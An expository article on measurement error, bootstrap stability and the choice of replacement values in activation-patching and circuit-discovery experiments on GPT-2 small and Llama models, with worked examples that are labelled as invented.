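# Noise and validation in causal intervention experiments on neural networks

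## What an intervention experiment measures and where error enters

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of its evidence comes from intervention experiments, in which a researcher overwrites the activity of one part of the network during a run and measures how much the output changes. A large change is evidence that the part matters for the behaviour under study.

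The networks are mostly transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. It then outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which processes each position separately. A *component* can be a head, a single neuron, a whole layer, or an edge between two of these. A component's *activation* is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. *Patching* means replacing that activation with another value during a run and measuring the change in the network's output.

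Researchers often publish the resulting number without an estimate of its uncertainty, a practice that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) criticize in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. The omission matters because the number depends on the prompts, the value that replaces the original activation and the state of the rest of the network. Repeating the experiment with other prompts will give a somewhat different number.

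### The name-completion task

Much of this research uses one small task, which is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* and studied how GPT-2 small performs it. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and it is convenient to study because it is tiny by current standards. The team generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random places, objects and names, using only single-token names.

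The usual score is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive score means that the model favours the right name. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model, reports roughly 80% accuracy on the task. This figure is probably lower because accuracy requires "Mary" to beat every other token in the vocabulary, while the logit difference compares only the two names. The logit difference is useful largely because it doesn't change when a component raises both names' logits equally, so it separates what makes the model choose between the two names from what makes it expect a name at all.

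Patching also needs a second prompt. The first, which elicits the behaviour, is the *clean prompt*. The *corrupted prompt* is a matched version that does not elicit it, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the same score, Mary minus John, turns negative. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupt the task by swapping the second occurrence of the subject's name, and average over 500 prompts. The two prompts share their length, grammar, store and drink, so patching between them can only find components that respond to the one thing that differs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that handles what both prompts have in common will appear unimportant, no matter how much the model relies on it.

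### One patching run in each direction

Suppose the clean prompt scores 3.0, the corrupted prompt scores −3.0, and the component of interest is one attention head, H. All numbers in this example are invented.

*Noising* puts a corrupted activation into a clean run:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the activation of H.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the score, 3.0.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the activation of H with the saved one. Every later component computes as usual from the altered input. The score is now 2.0.

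The effect is the drop in score:

effect = Y(clean) − Y(patched) = 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0

where Y is the score of a run. The effect is positive when the component supports the behaviour. Sign conventions differ between papers, and Méloux and colleagues subtract the other way round, so that a helpful component gets a negative number.

*Denoising* goes in the opposite direction. The researcher saves the activation of H from the clean run, runs the corrupted prompt, and overwrites H with the clean value. Say that the score climbs from −3.0 to −1.5. The customary way to report this is as a *normalised recovery*, the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

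recovery = (Y(patched) − Y(corrupted)) / (Y(clean) − Y(corrupted)) = (−1.5 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.25

A recovery of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. Values can fall outside that range, since some heads lower the right answer's score and restoring them makes the result worse. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) clips every value to between 0 and 1, which makes the statistics easier but turns each negative recovery into a zero and so raises the average. With a swapped-name prompt, a patch that damages the output so much that both names get the same logit yields a score of 0, which the formula converts to a recovery of 0.5, so that value should not be read as half of the mechanism.

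In the example, noising removed 1.0 of the 6.0 points that separate the prompts, and denoising restored 1.5. Both figures are correct. They differ because the rest of the network is clean during noising and corrupted during denoising, which changes how much H contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two hypothetical circuits. If the output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, so noising finds both. Denoising finds neither, because restoring one achieves nothing while the other remains corrupted. If either A or B is enough by itself, denoising finds both, but noising finds neither because the uncorrupted one still produces the output. Real models contain this kind of redundancy in the form of backup heads. Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it, so the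 definition of a reported effect is incomplete without the direction.

### Where the method came from

The procedure comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how a treatment works through intermediate steps. In the textbook example, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the illness. The part of the drug's effect that occurs through the aspirin is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps.

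Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. On the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 small gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes on the "man" prompt, which is noising. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the neuron at its value from the "nurse" prompt, which is the same run that denoising uses. They expressed both effects as proportional changes in the ratio, so their figures are not comparable with differences in logits.

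In the old vocabulary, the total effect of swapping the name in the invented example is 6.0, from 3.0 down to −3.0. The direct effect is what remains when H keeps its clean value, 3.0 − (−1.5) = 4.5. The indirect effect is the noising result, 1.0. These two effects sum to 5.5, and the 0.5 missing from the total is the difference between the denoising and noising results. The two directions therefore agree whenever the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Vig and colleagues found that the effects nearly added up for gender bias, which surprised them given how nonlinear the model is.

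Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, popularized the denoising version under the name causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Instead of using a second prompt, they added random noise to the numerical representation of the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Applying the recovery formula to these averages gives a little under half. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, still describes patching as using two prompts and three runs, and adds that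 researchers in practice sweep across layers, positions and many prompt pairs.

A researcher can run the same prompt through the same neural network under any intervention, so, as Vig and colleagues note, the central difficulty of causal inference does not arise. A doctor, by contrast, cannot observe the same person both with and without a drug, and so has to compare groups of people and account for how they differ.

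### Why a deterministic network gives a random estimate

When both outcomes are available exactly, the effect of a fixed intervention on a fixed prompt has no measurement error. Running the experiment twice gives an effect of 1.0 both times, apart from rounding.

Researchers usually want to know the effect of head H on a kind of sentence, not just on one sentence about a store, and they test only a sample of that kind. Asiaee points out that the network is deterministic, and that results are random only because researchers sample the inputs and the interventions. Another researcher would draw different names and templates and get a different average. The replacement value is often sampled too, for example when it comes from a prompt with three random names or, in causal tracing, from noise. In experiments that have the model write text instead of reading off its logits, the output is also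 a sample, so the same prompt and intervention can give different results on different trials.

It helps to write down the quantity that all these samples are supposed to estimate. Statisticians call it the *estimand*. For an intervention experiment it is an average over two stated distributions:

θ = average of effect(x, i), over prompts x from the distribution D and interventions i from the distribution Π

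D describes the population of prompts, and Π describes the population of interventions. For the name task, a full estimand could be the mean drop in the Mary-minus-John logit difference when head H's output at every position is replaced with its output on the same prompt with the second name swapped. The mean is over prompts from the 15 templates, with names drawn at random. The component and the replacement rule are fixed here, so each prompt determines the intervention. If the replacement instead comes from a randomly drawn prompt, Π includes variation in the intervention even for a fixed prompt.

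The measured effect of an intervention can depend on which prompts are used. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions Mary a second time ("Mary had a good day") between the two halves of the prompt. Although they had not intervened on any component, the model's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it now preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. An effect estimated on the original templates may therefore not hold for prompts like these, no matter how many prompts were used to estimate it.

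### Standard error and confidence interval on ten prompts

Suppose that a researcher applies noising to head H on ten prompts and gets the following effects, again invented:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The mean effect is 10.0 / 10 = 1.0, which is the estimate of θ. To judge how far to trust it, we first measure how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt. The squared differences between each effect and the mean add up to 4.82. We divide this sum by nine (one less than the number of prompts, because the mean came from the same data) and take the square root. The result, 0.73, is the *standard deviation*, the typical distance of a single prompt's effect from the mean.

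The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would take with unlimited data from the same source. For a mean it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts:

standard error = 0.73 / √10 = 0.23

A 95% *confidence interval* extends a multiple of the standard error on either side of the estimate. With ten prompts and roughly bell-shaped effects, the multiple is 2.26; with hundreds of prompts, it approaches 1.96. Here the interval is 1.0 ± 0.52, or 0.48 to 1.52. The 95% describes the procedure. If many researchers each drew ten prompts and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain θ.

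Ten prompts are therefore enough to conclude that H supports the behaviour on average, but far too few to give the size of its effect to one decimal place. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error. A thousand prompts with the same spread would reduce it to 0.023 and narrow the interval to about 0.95 to 1.05. The standard deviation would stay near 0.73, because it measures how much the effect varies between prompts. H would still do slight harm on prompt 7, however many prompts were added. People often confuse the standard error with the standard deviation, so error bars are hard to interpret unless the caption specifies which one they show.

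The calculation also rests on three assumptions. The first is that the ten prompts are independent draws from D. Ten prompts from a single template are not, because they share the template's quirks. The second is that the researcher fixed the number of prompts beforehand. Asiaee accepts ordinary intervals of this kind for a large sample fixed in advance, but warns that they fail if the researcher keeps checking and stops when the result looks good. The third is that the researcher was interested in H from the start. If the researcher instead tested all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and none had any effect, about seven of the intervals would still exclude zero.

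Error from randomness shared across prompts is easier to overlook. If the researcher draws a new random replacement value for each prompt, the measured effects vary with both the prompt and the replacement, and the standard error accounts for both. If the researcher uses one random replacement for all ten prompts, its peculiarities shift all ten effects together. The standard error does not include this shift, which the researcher can average out by drawing more replacement values but not by adding more prompts.

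### Variance, bias and a change of question

The last calculation dealt only with *variance*, which is how much an estimate changes from one sample to the next. More data of the right kind reduces variance. A standard error measures it, as does a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on datasets redrawn with replacement from the original.

*Bias* is a systematic gap between what a procedure estimates and the estimand. Suppose a researcher saves time by replacing real patching with a gradient-based approximation that returns 0.8 on average when the true effect is 1.0. Going from ten prompts to a million only narrows the confidence interval around 0.8, until it excludes the true effect. Biased sampling can also produce a precise but wrong estimate. Asiaee considers a researcher who notices some failures and then tests more interventions like them. This is a sensible way to find faults, but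 the plain average of the results overstates how common they are, so the researcher must reweight the results to recover the original estimand. A standard error can't reveal bias because it measures only variation within the data. Detecting bias requires an outside reference, such as exact patching on a subset of the prompts.

Two experiments can disagree without either being wrong if they estimate different quantities. Asiaee took a small network that classifies handwritten digits and reduced one of its layers from 512 units to 256. He then overwrote matching units in the original and reduced networks with values from another image, and checked how often the two gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, the networks agreed in 99.0% of tests. When the chance was 50%, they agreed in 68.9% of 5,000 tests, with a margin of less than five points either way. Sampling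 noise cannot explain a gap of thirty points, and more tests would only make both estimates more precise. The results differ because changing the chance of replacement changed Π, and therefore the quantity being estimated, even though the networks stayed the same.

The choice of corrupted prompt also changes the question in the name task. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter the sentence. Replacing a name with a new one, while keeping the pattern of repetition, shows where the model represents the names themselves. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice", so that no name repeats, picks out components that respond to the repetition. A head can score high on one test and near zero on the other, so it makes no sense to pool the results. Méloux and colleagues take the same view of noise strength: a researcher who increases the noise is asking which components carry the effect of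 a large disturbance instead of a small one. They distinguish this sensitivity to method from sampling variance, which is useful because the two need different remedies. More data helps with sampling variance, but researchers can address sensitivity to method only by stating which question they asked, and perhaps by asking several.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers usually measure the effects of single components as a step towards a larger claim. They may claim that a subset of components, called a *circuit*, carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups for the name task. In outline, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

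The standard test of a proposed circuit is *faithfulness*: how much of the full model's behaviour remains when one patches everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every attention head outside their circuit with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template. Averaging over the task's own prompts would have preserved the repetition that the circuit is supposed to detect, because a name repeats in every one of them. The full model's mean logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, a faithfulness of 87%.

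That percentage is subject to the same errors as the other estimates in this section. Sampling error in the 3.56 is negligible, given 100,000 prompts. The choice of replacement value matters more, because using a different average changes the quantity that the 87% estimates. Even a perfect measurement of faithfulness would not show that the circuit is the right one. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler circuit that omits two of the seven groups, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than their own circuit did. They preferred the larger circuit because the simpler one stopped tracking the model once they disabled the same heads in both. Asiaee likewise notes that his intervals measure how precisely a stated quantity has been estimated, not whether the explanation behind it captures how the network works.

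## How much effects vary across prompts in GPT-2 small

The ten effects of head H in the last section were made up, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.73. Méloux and colleagues measured how much effects vary across prompts in GPT-2 small. They also asked whether this variation changes which circuit researchers find when they repeat the search on slightly different prompts.

Their study measures the effects of edges. An edge carries the output of one component to one later component, so patching it directly changes only what the later component receives. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Measuring the exact effect of one edge on one prompt takes a separate run of the network, so measuring every edge on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Because exact measurement requires so many runs, the team did it only in GPT-2 small and only on two tasks, the name task and one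 called Greater-Than. Greater-Than uses prompts like "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11", which the model should continue with a two-digit number above 42. The corrupted prompt changes the 42 to 01.

For the circuits, the team added a subject-verb agreement task, in which the model must choose a verb to follow a singular or plural noun. They also added two larger models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and a version tuned to follow instructions, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Calculating exact effects would have taken far too much computation, so they scored the edges with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that estimates the effects of all edges from gradients. This adds error, which a later section discusses. The search keeps the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores. If these do not form a path from input to output, it adds more edges, up to 2,000, until they do. Many of the final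 circuits have fewer than 30 edges.

### The spread of one edge's effect

In the exact measurements, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, such an edge has an effect between zero and twice its average on about 95% of prompts, and an effect of the opposite sign on about 2%. The average is therefore a poor guide to the edge's effect on any one prompt, even when it is taken over many prompts.

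The average can still be estimated precisely. With a standard deviation of half the mean, the standard error is 5% of the mean for 100 independent prompts, 1.6% for 1,000 and 0.5% for 10,000. An error of 1.6% is small by the standards of most experiments, and that precision is enough for anyone who only wants to know the average effect of a particular edge.

Méloux and colleagues are more pessimistic. They report that the standard deviation of the gradient-based scores often exceeds the mean, which puts the signal-to-noise ratio for a single prompt below 1. Averaging over 1,000 prompts improves that ratio about 32-fold, so a standard deviation equal to the mean leaves a standard error of about 3.2% of the mean. If circuits change a lot from one dataset to the next, imprecise averages explain at most part of the change.

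### The bootstrap

A mean has a simple formula for its standard error, but a set of edges does not. The bootstrap gets around this by repeating the whole analysis on altered copies of the data:

1. Start from the original dataset of N pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.
2. Draw N pairs from it at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some pairs come up several times and others not at all.
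3. Score every edge on the redrawn dataset and select a circuit, exactly as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Doing this 100 times, as in this study, gives 100 circuits.
5. Compare every circuit with every other, which makes 4,950 pairs, and average the overlap.

One possible bootstrap redraw of the ten prompts from the last section is 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6, 8, 9 and 10. It misses prompts 2, 5 and 7, and its mean effect is 1.1 instead of 1.0. Over many redraws, the means would have a standard deviation of about 0.22, close to the 0.23 that the formula gave. The bootstrap is unnecessary when a formula exists, but this agreement is a reason to trust it for quantities that have no formula.

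Each prompt is put back after it is drawn, because otherwise drawing N prompts would return the original dataset every time. As a result, a redrawn dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts. A given prompt has a 1 − 1/N chance of missing one draw and a (1 − 1/N)^N chance of missing all N, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, for large N. Any two redrawn datasets share only about 40% of the original prompts (0.63 × 0.63).

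The bootstrap only redraws prompts that the researcher already has. If the original dataset lacks some kind of sentence, every redraw lacks it too, and a bias in the scoring method affects all 100 circuits. When many prompts share a template, redrawing whole templates is better, because redrawing the prompts one by one understates the variation.

### How much the circuits overlapped

The study measures overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. It runs from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. When circuits partly overlap, the index is lower than the percentage of edges they share. For example, two circuits of 20 edges each that share 15 have 75% of their edges in common, but their index is 15/25 = 0.6 because they have 25 distinct edges between them.

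Besides the bootstrap, the team tested new datasets generated from the same source and paraphrased versions of the prompts. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 on new datasets and 0.799 under paraphrase. Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges at an index of 0.561, and about 89% at 0.8. Chance doesn't explain any of these figures, because two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small would share even one edge only about once in 80 tries.

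It is tempting to conclude that rewording prompts disturbs a circuit less than resampling them does. But the three means do not cover the same experiments. The team did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, because a grammar generates them, so the paraphrase figure averages five combinations of model and task while the other two average eight. The published results break down as follows, with no entry for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than:

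| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verbs | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
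| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verbs | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Mean of all available | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the first five rows | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On the five combinations that all three procedures share, the bootstrap figure drops to 0.43. The verb task had raised it, partly through GPT-2 small's score of 1.00, which is less impressive because that circuit has only one edge. The figure is 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, but this difference comes entirely from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than. Without that row, the figures are 0.81 for new datasets and 0.79 for paraphrases.

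The same mismatch distorts the figures for *circuit error*, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. On the five shared combinations, the mean error is 0.38 for the bootstrap, 0.16 for new datasets and 0.15 for paraphrases, so the last two are nearly equal. The published means are 0.440, 0.300 and 0.150, which make the error look twice as high for new datasets as for paraphrases. A fairly stable circuit can still describe the model badly. The verb circuits in the two Llama models give a different prediction from the full model on 74% to 80% of prompts, yet their overlap under the bootstrap is among the highest in the table.

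The bootstrap figure is still low after the correction, which is hard to explain. In theory, redrawn datasets should differ from one another about as much as new datasets of the same size do. Méloux and colleagues suggest that sampling noise changes which individual edges are found, while the general mechanism is more stable when the wording changes. That doesn't explain why new datasets, which also contain sampling noise, gave so much more overlap, or why Llama-3.2-1B's errors on the name task were 66% under the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets. The team had two sources for name-task prompts, an existing dataset and the program that Wang and colleagues wrote to generate them, so the bootstrap and the new datasets may have used different prompts, or different numbers of them. I would not interpret the gap between 0.43 and 0.75 until someone repeats both procedures on datasets that match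 in size and origin.

### Why small errors can change which edges are selected

Averages that are accurate to 1.6% can still produce unstable circuits, because selecting edges is an all-or-nothing step. Suppose that a search keeps the four highest-scoring edges out of six, and that two researchers each score the edges on their own 1,000 prompts. All numbers are invented, with a standard deviation of half the mean:

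| Edge | True mean effect | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.506 (kept) | 0.493 (kept) |
| B | 0.300 | 0.297 (kept) | 0.304 (kept) |
| C | 0.203 | 0.205 (kept) | 0.199 |
| D | 0.201 | 0.202 (kept) | 0.198 |
| E | 0.199 | 0.197 | 0.203 (kept) |
| F | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.200 (kept) |

No estimate is off by more than about 2%, yet one researcher reports the circuit A, B, C, D and the other reports A, B, E, F. The circuits share two of six distinct edges, a Jaccard index of 0.33. Both include A and B because those edges score far above the cut-off. The other four score so close to it that small errors determine which ones are included.

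Adding prompts reduces the noise in average effects slowly. If the effects of D and E vary independently across prompts, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.0045 at 1,000 prompts, more than twice the true difference of 0.002. Reducing the standard error to half the true difference would require about 20,000 prompts. If the true difference were half as large, it would require about 80,000.

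Distinguishing the two circuits may not be worth the effort. The true effects of the first circuit's edges sum to 1.204 and those of the second to 1.196, so if effects were additive, the two circuits would be almost equally strong. The Jaccard index counts a swap between D and E as heavily as the loss of A. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an index weighted by importance might show that the most important edges stay the same while the less important ones change.

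The index also depends on the size of the circuit. Swapping one edge lowers it from 1 to 0.90 in a circuit of 20 edges, but to 0.75 in a circuit of seven. When the team compared settings on the name task, the standard form of EAP-IG gave a circuit of 20 edges in GPT-2 small and seven in each Llama model. The study found that circuits are less stable in larger models, but some of the lower overlap in the Llama models could come from their smaller circuits.

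The experiments cover only EAP-IG and its relatives, but the authors argue that the problem is more general. Any search for a small circuit has to average scores over a finite set of prompts and then decide which edges to keep, so small errors in the scores can lead to a different circuit.

Better scores can still reduce the instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four datasets of 1,000 prompts each from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits at a range of sizes. They tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. Their scoring method, CEAP, gave overlaps at least as high as those of EAP-IG, and its circuits were about equally faithful. Both methods used the same number of prompts, so any increase in overlap came from the scores. Four datasets are too few to settle small differences. They also ran the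 search separately for each prompt template, so their overlaps are not directly comparable with the 0.561.

### Sensitivity to the settings

A researcher who keeps the prompts fixed still has to choose a scoring method, a replacement value and a rule for combining the several scores that go into an edge's final score. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these settings and compared each resulting circuit with a median circuit computed across all seven. (They also varied the strength of the noise used to corrupt prompts, which the next section covers.)

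In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, the median circuit has 28 edges and matches the one that EAP-IG finds with average activations as replacement values and a sum as the combining rule. Using activations from the corrupted prompt instead gives a circuit of 16 edges and an overlap of 0.571 (16/28), so all 16 edges belong to the median circuit. Changing the sum to a median as well gives a circuit of ten edges, only three of which are in the median circuit, for an overlap of 0.086 (3/35). A median is less sensitive to extreme values than a sum, so an edge that ranks highly because of a few very large scores can drop out.

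Two circuits can have a low index without conflicting, because one may be much larger and contain the other. In Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, one scoring method produced a circuit of 448 edges, whose overlap with the seven-edge median circuit is 0.016. Since 7/448 rounds to 0.016, the large circuit must contain all seven edges of the small one. Reporting circuit sizes alongside the index makes such cases easy to spot.

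The team also varied the settings and the data together for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, which produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit. Of those, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and seven in more than 70%. The most common edge, from the second-to-last feed-forward block to the output, was in 91.5%. The searches selected edges from the same small part of the network, but they rarely returned exactly the same set.

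### Instability and non-identifiability

Circuits can vary because the data are limited, or because several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well. The second problem is called *non-identifiability*, and even unlimited data could not resolve it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it in a tiny network that computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The paper reports 85 circuits that each reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly on all four possible inputs, so no further data could decide between them.

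The variance study measures instability, the observed change in circuits when the data or settings change. According to the study, instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since sampling noise and approximation error can also cause it. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the overlaps sometimes cluster around several separate values. The search may be moving between a few distinct circuits that all work, but the clusters could equally come from a few edges near the cut-off, as in the table above.

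Stability does not rule out non-identifiability either. With enough prompts, a search that keeps the 30 highest-scoring edges will find the same 30 every time, barring exact ties, even if many other circuits perform equally well. A bootstrap can show that a search is repeatable, but checking whether the circuit is unique requires looking for other circuits that pass the same tests.

The comparison of settings does not clearly provide such circuits. On Greater-Than, the ten-edge and 28-edge circuits share only three edges and have almost the same error, 20% and 19%. But all five settings that use the corrupted prompt's activations have an error of 20%, although their circuits range from 10 to 23 edges. We would expect this if the circuits worked equally well, but also if none of them had much influence on the output. Measuring the error with every edge patched, so that no circuit remains,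 would help to tell these explanations apart.

### A proposed threshold for stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a circuit also report its mean Jaccard index and how much its error varies under the bootstrap. They propose a mean index above 0.8, over at least 100 redraws, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and stress that this threshold is tentative. Only one of the eight combinations in their bootstrap results meets it, the one with a single-edge circuit. A fixed threshold is stricter for small circuits, since swapping one edge puts a seven-edge circuit below 0.8, while a 20-edge circuit stays above it even after two swaps.

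They also suggest describing a distribution over possible circuits instead of seeking a single true one. A researcher can use the bootstrap results for this by counting how often each edge appears in the 100 circuits. In the invented example, A and B would appear in nearly all of the circuits and the other four edges in only some. These counts are more informative than either list of four edges or an average overlap.

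*Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit's structure stays the same when the dataset changes within a stated bound. This would keep the circuit from depending on the accidental choice of a few prompts, but it would not cover a change of scoring rule, which was enough to leave only three edges in common on Greater-Than.

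## How the replacement value changes the result

The same attention head, tested on the same prompts, can have a large effect with one replacement value and almost none with another. If the replacement is random, part of the difference is sampling noise, which more draws reduce. More data of the same kind won't remove the rest, which arises because each kind of replacement measures a different effect, or because the replacement pushes the network into a state that it never reaches by itself.

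### The common replacement values

Suppose that head H outputs a single number on the name task, 6 when the right answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John". Suppose also that the Mary-minus-John score rises by one for every unit of this output. On a prompt where "Mary" is right, the usual replacements have these effects (all numbers are invented):

| Replacement | Value put in | Effect | Question it answers |
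|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | What does the output lose if H contributes nothing at all? |
| Mean | 5, the average over prompts | 1 | What does it lose if H stops distinguishing between prompts? |
| Resampled | 6 or 4, from a random prompt | 0 or 2, average 1 | What happens if H responds to some other prompt? |
| Corrupted prompt | 4 | 2 | How much does H contribute to the difference between these two prompts? |
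| Gaussian noise | 6 plus a random number | 0 on average | How sensitive is the output to a disturbance of this size? |
| Optimal | 5, the constant that does least damage | 1 | How much must the output lose if H has the same value on every prompt? |

Replacing H's output with zero has by far the largest effect, because it also removes the 5 units that H adds on every prompt, regardless of the names. Researchers should exclude those 5 units when they want to know which heads detect the repeated name, but include them when they want to delete heads to make the network smaller.

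Resampling and the mean agree in the example only because the score is linear in the activation. If the score depended on the activation's distance from 5, a resampled value would leave the score unchanged, while the mean would lower it. The effect of noise similarly averages to zero because upward and downward disturbances cancel. Causal tracing, however, adds noise to the prompt's words rather than to the component under test.

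A researcher can't tell in advance whether the choice of replacement value will matter. Even a researcher who uses the mean can average over all positions in the prompt or separately for each position. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues found a 28-edge circuit using the overall mean. The position-by-position mean gave 33 edges, only 14 of them in common, and raised the error from 19% to 41%. But on the name task in GPT-2 small, the overall mean and the corrupted prompt's activations gave exactly the same 20 edges.

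### Gaussian noise and swapped tokens

By 2023, researchers had two main ways of corrupting a prompt. Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings (input vectors) of the key words. Others replaced the key words with similar ones. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on five tasks, setting the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. They used denoising, so the corruption determined the state of everything outside the component under test.

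| Task | Model and prompts | Noise compared with swapped tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | GPT-2 XL, 145 pairs | Peak effect 2 to 5 times higher with noise |
| Name task | GPT-2 small, 500 prompts | Different sets of heads |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small, 300 prompts | Partly different heads, and noisier results with noise |
| Completing Python documentation | Four-layer model, 200 prompts | Same two leading heads, different lesser ones |
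| Arithmetic | GPT-J (6 billion parameters), up to 200 prompts | Peak up to 4 times higher with swaps for addition and subtraction, about equal for multiplication |

The factual recall result mattered most at the time, because Meng and colleagues had concluded from noise experiments that early-middle feed-forward layers hold facts. Restoring five neighbouring layers at once gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost vanished with swapped tokens. The difference was reversed in the arithmetic results, so noise does not inflate every peak, and Zhang and Nanda say they do not regard the noise results as illusory.

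On the name task, they counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average across heads. When they scored by the probability of the right name, noise and swaps each detected six of the 13 heads in the five groups they looked for, but not the same six. On Greater-Than, they describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint, which overstates the difference a little. By the logit difference, each method detected five supporting heads, and three of these were the same. Noise also detected three heads with negative effects, while swaps detected none.

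The choice of which word to corrupt mattered at least as much. Experiments that corrupted the second mention of the repeated name missed at least two of the three *name movers*, the heads that copy the right name to the output. With the first two names corrupted instead, five of the six combinations of corruption method and score detected all three name movers, but none of the six detected the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Either experiment alone would have missed heads that Wang and colleagues had found.

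Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal operation as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise left attention split, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. This split is weak evidence on its own, because a network that had only lost the information about which name was repeated would probably show it too. Stronger evidence came from restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers, which recovered the logit difference completely after a swap (a normalised recovery of 1.04) but only about halfway after noise (0.49). Noise also made one early head that helps with the task appear to hurt it. They call all this tentative.

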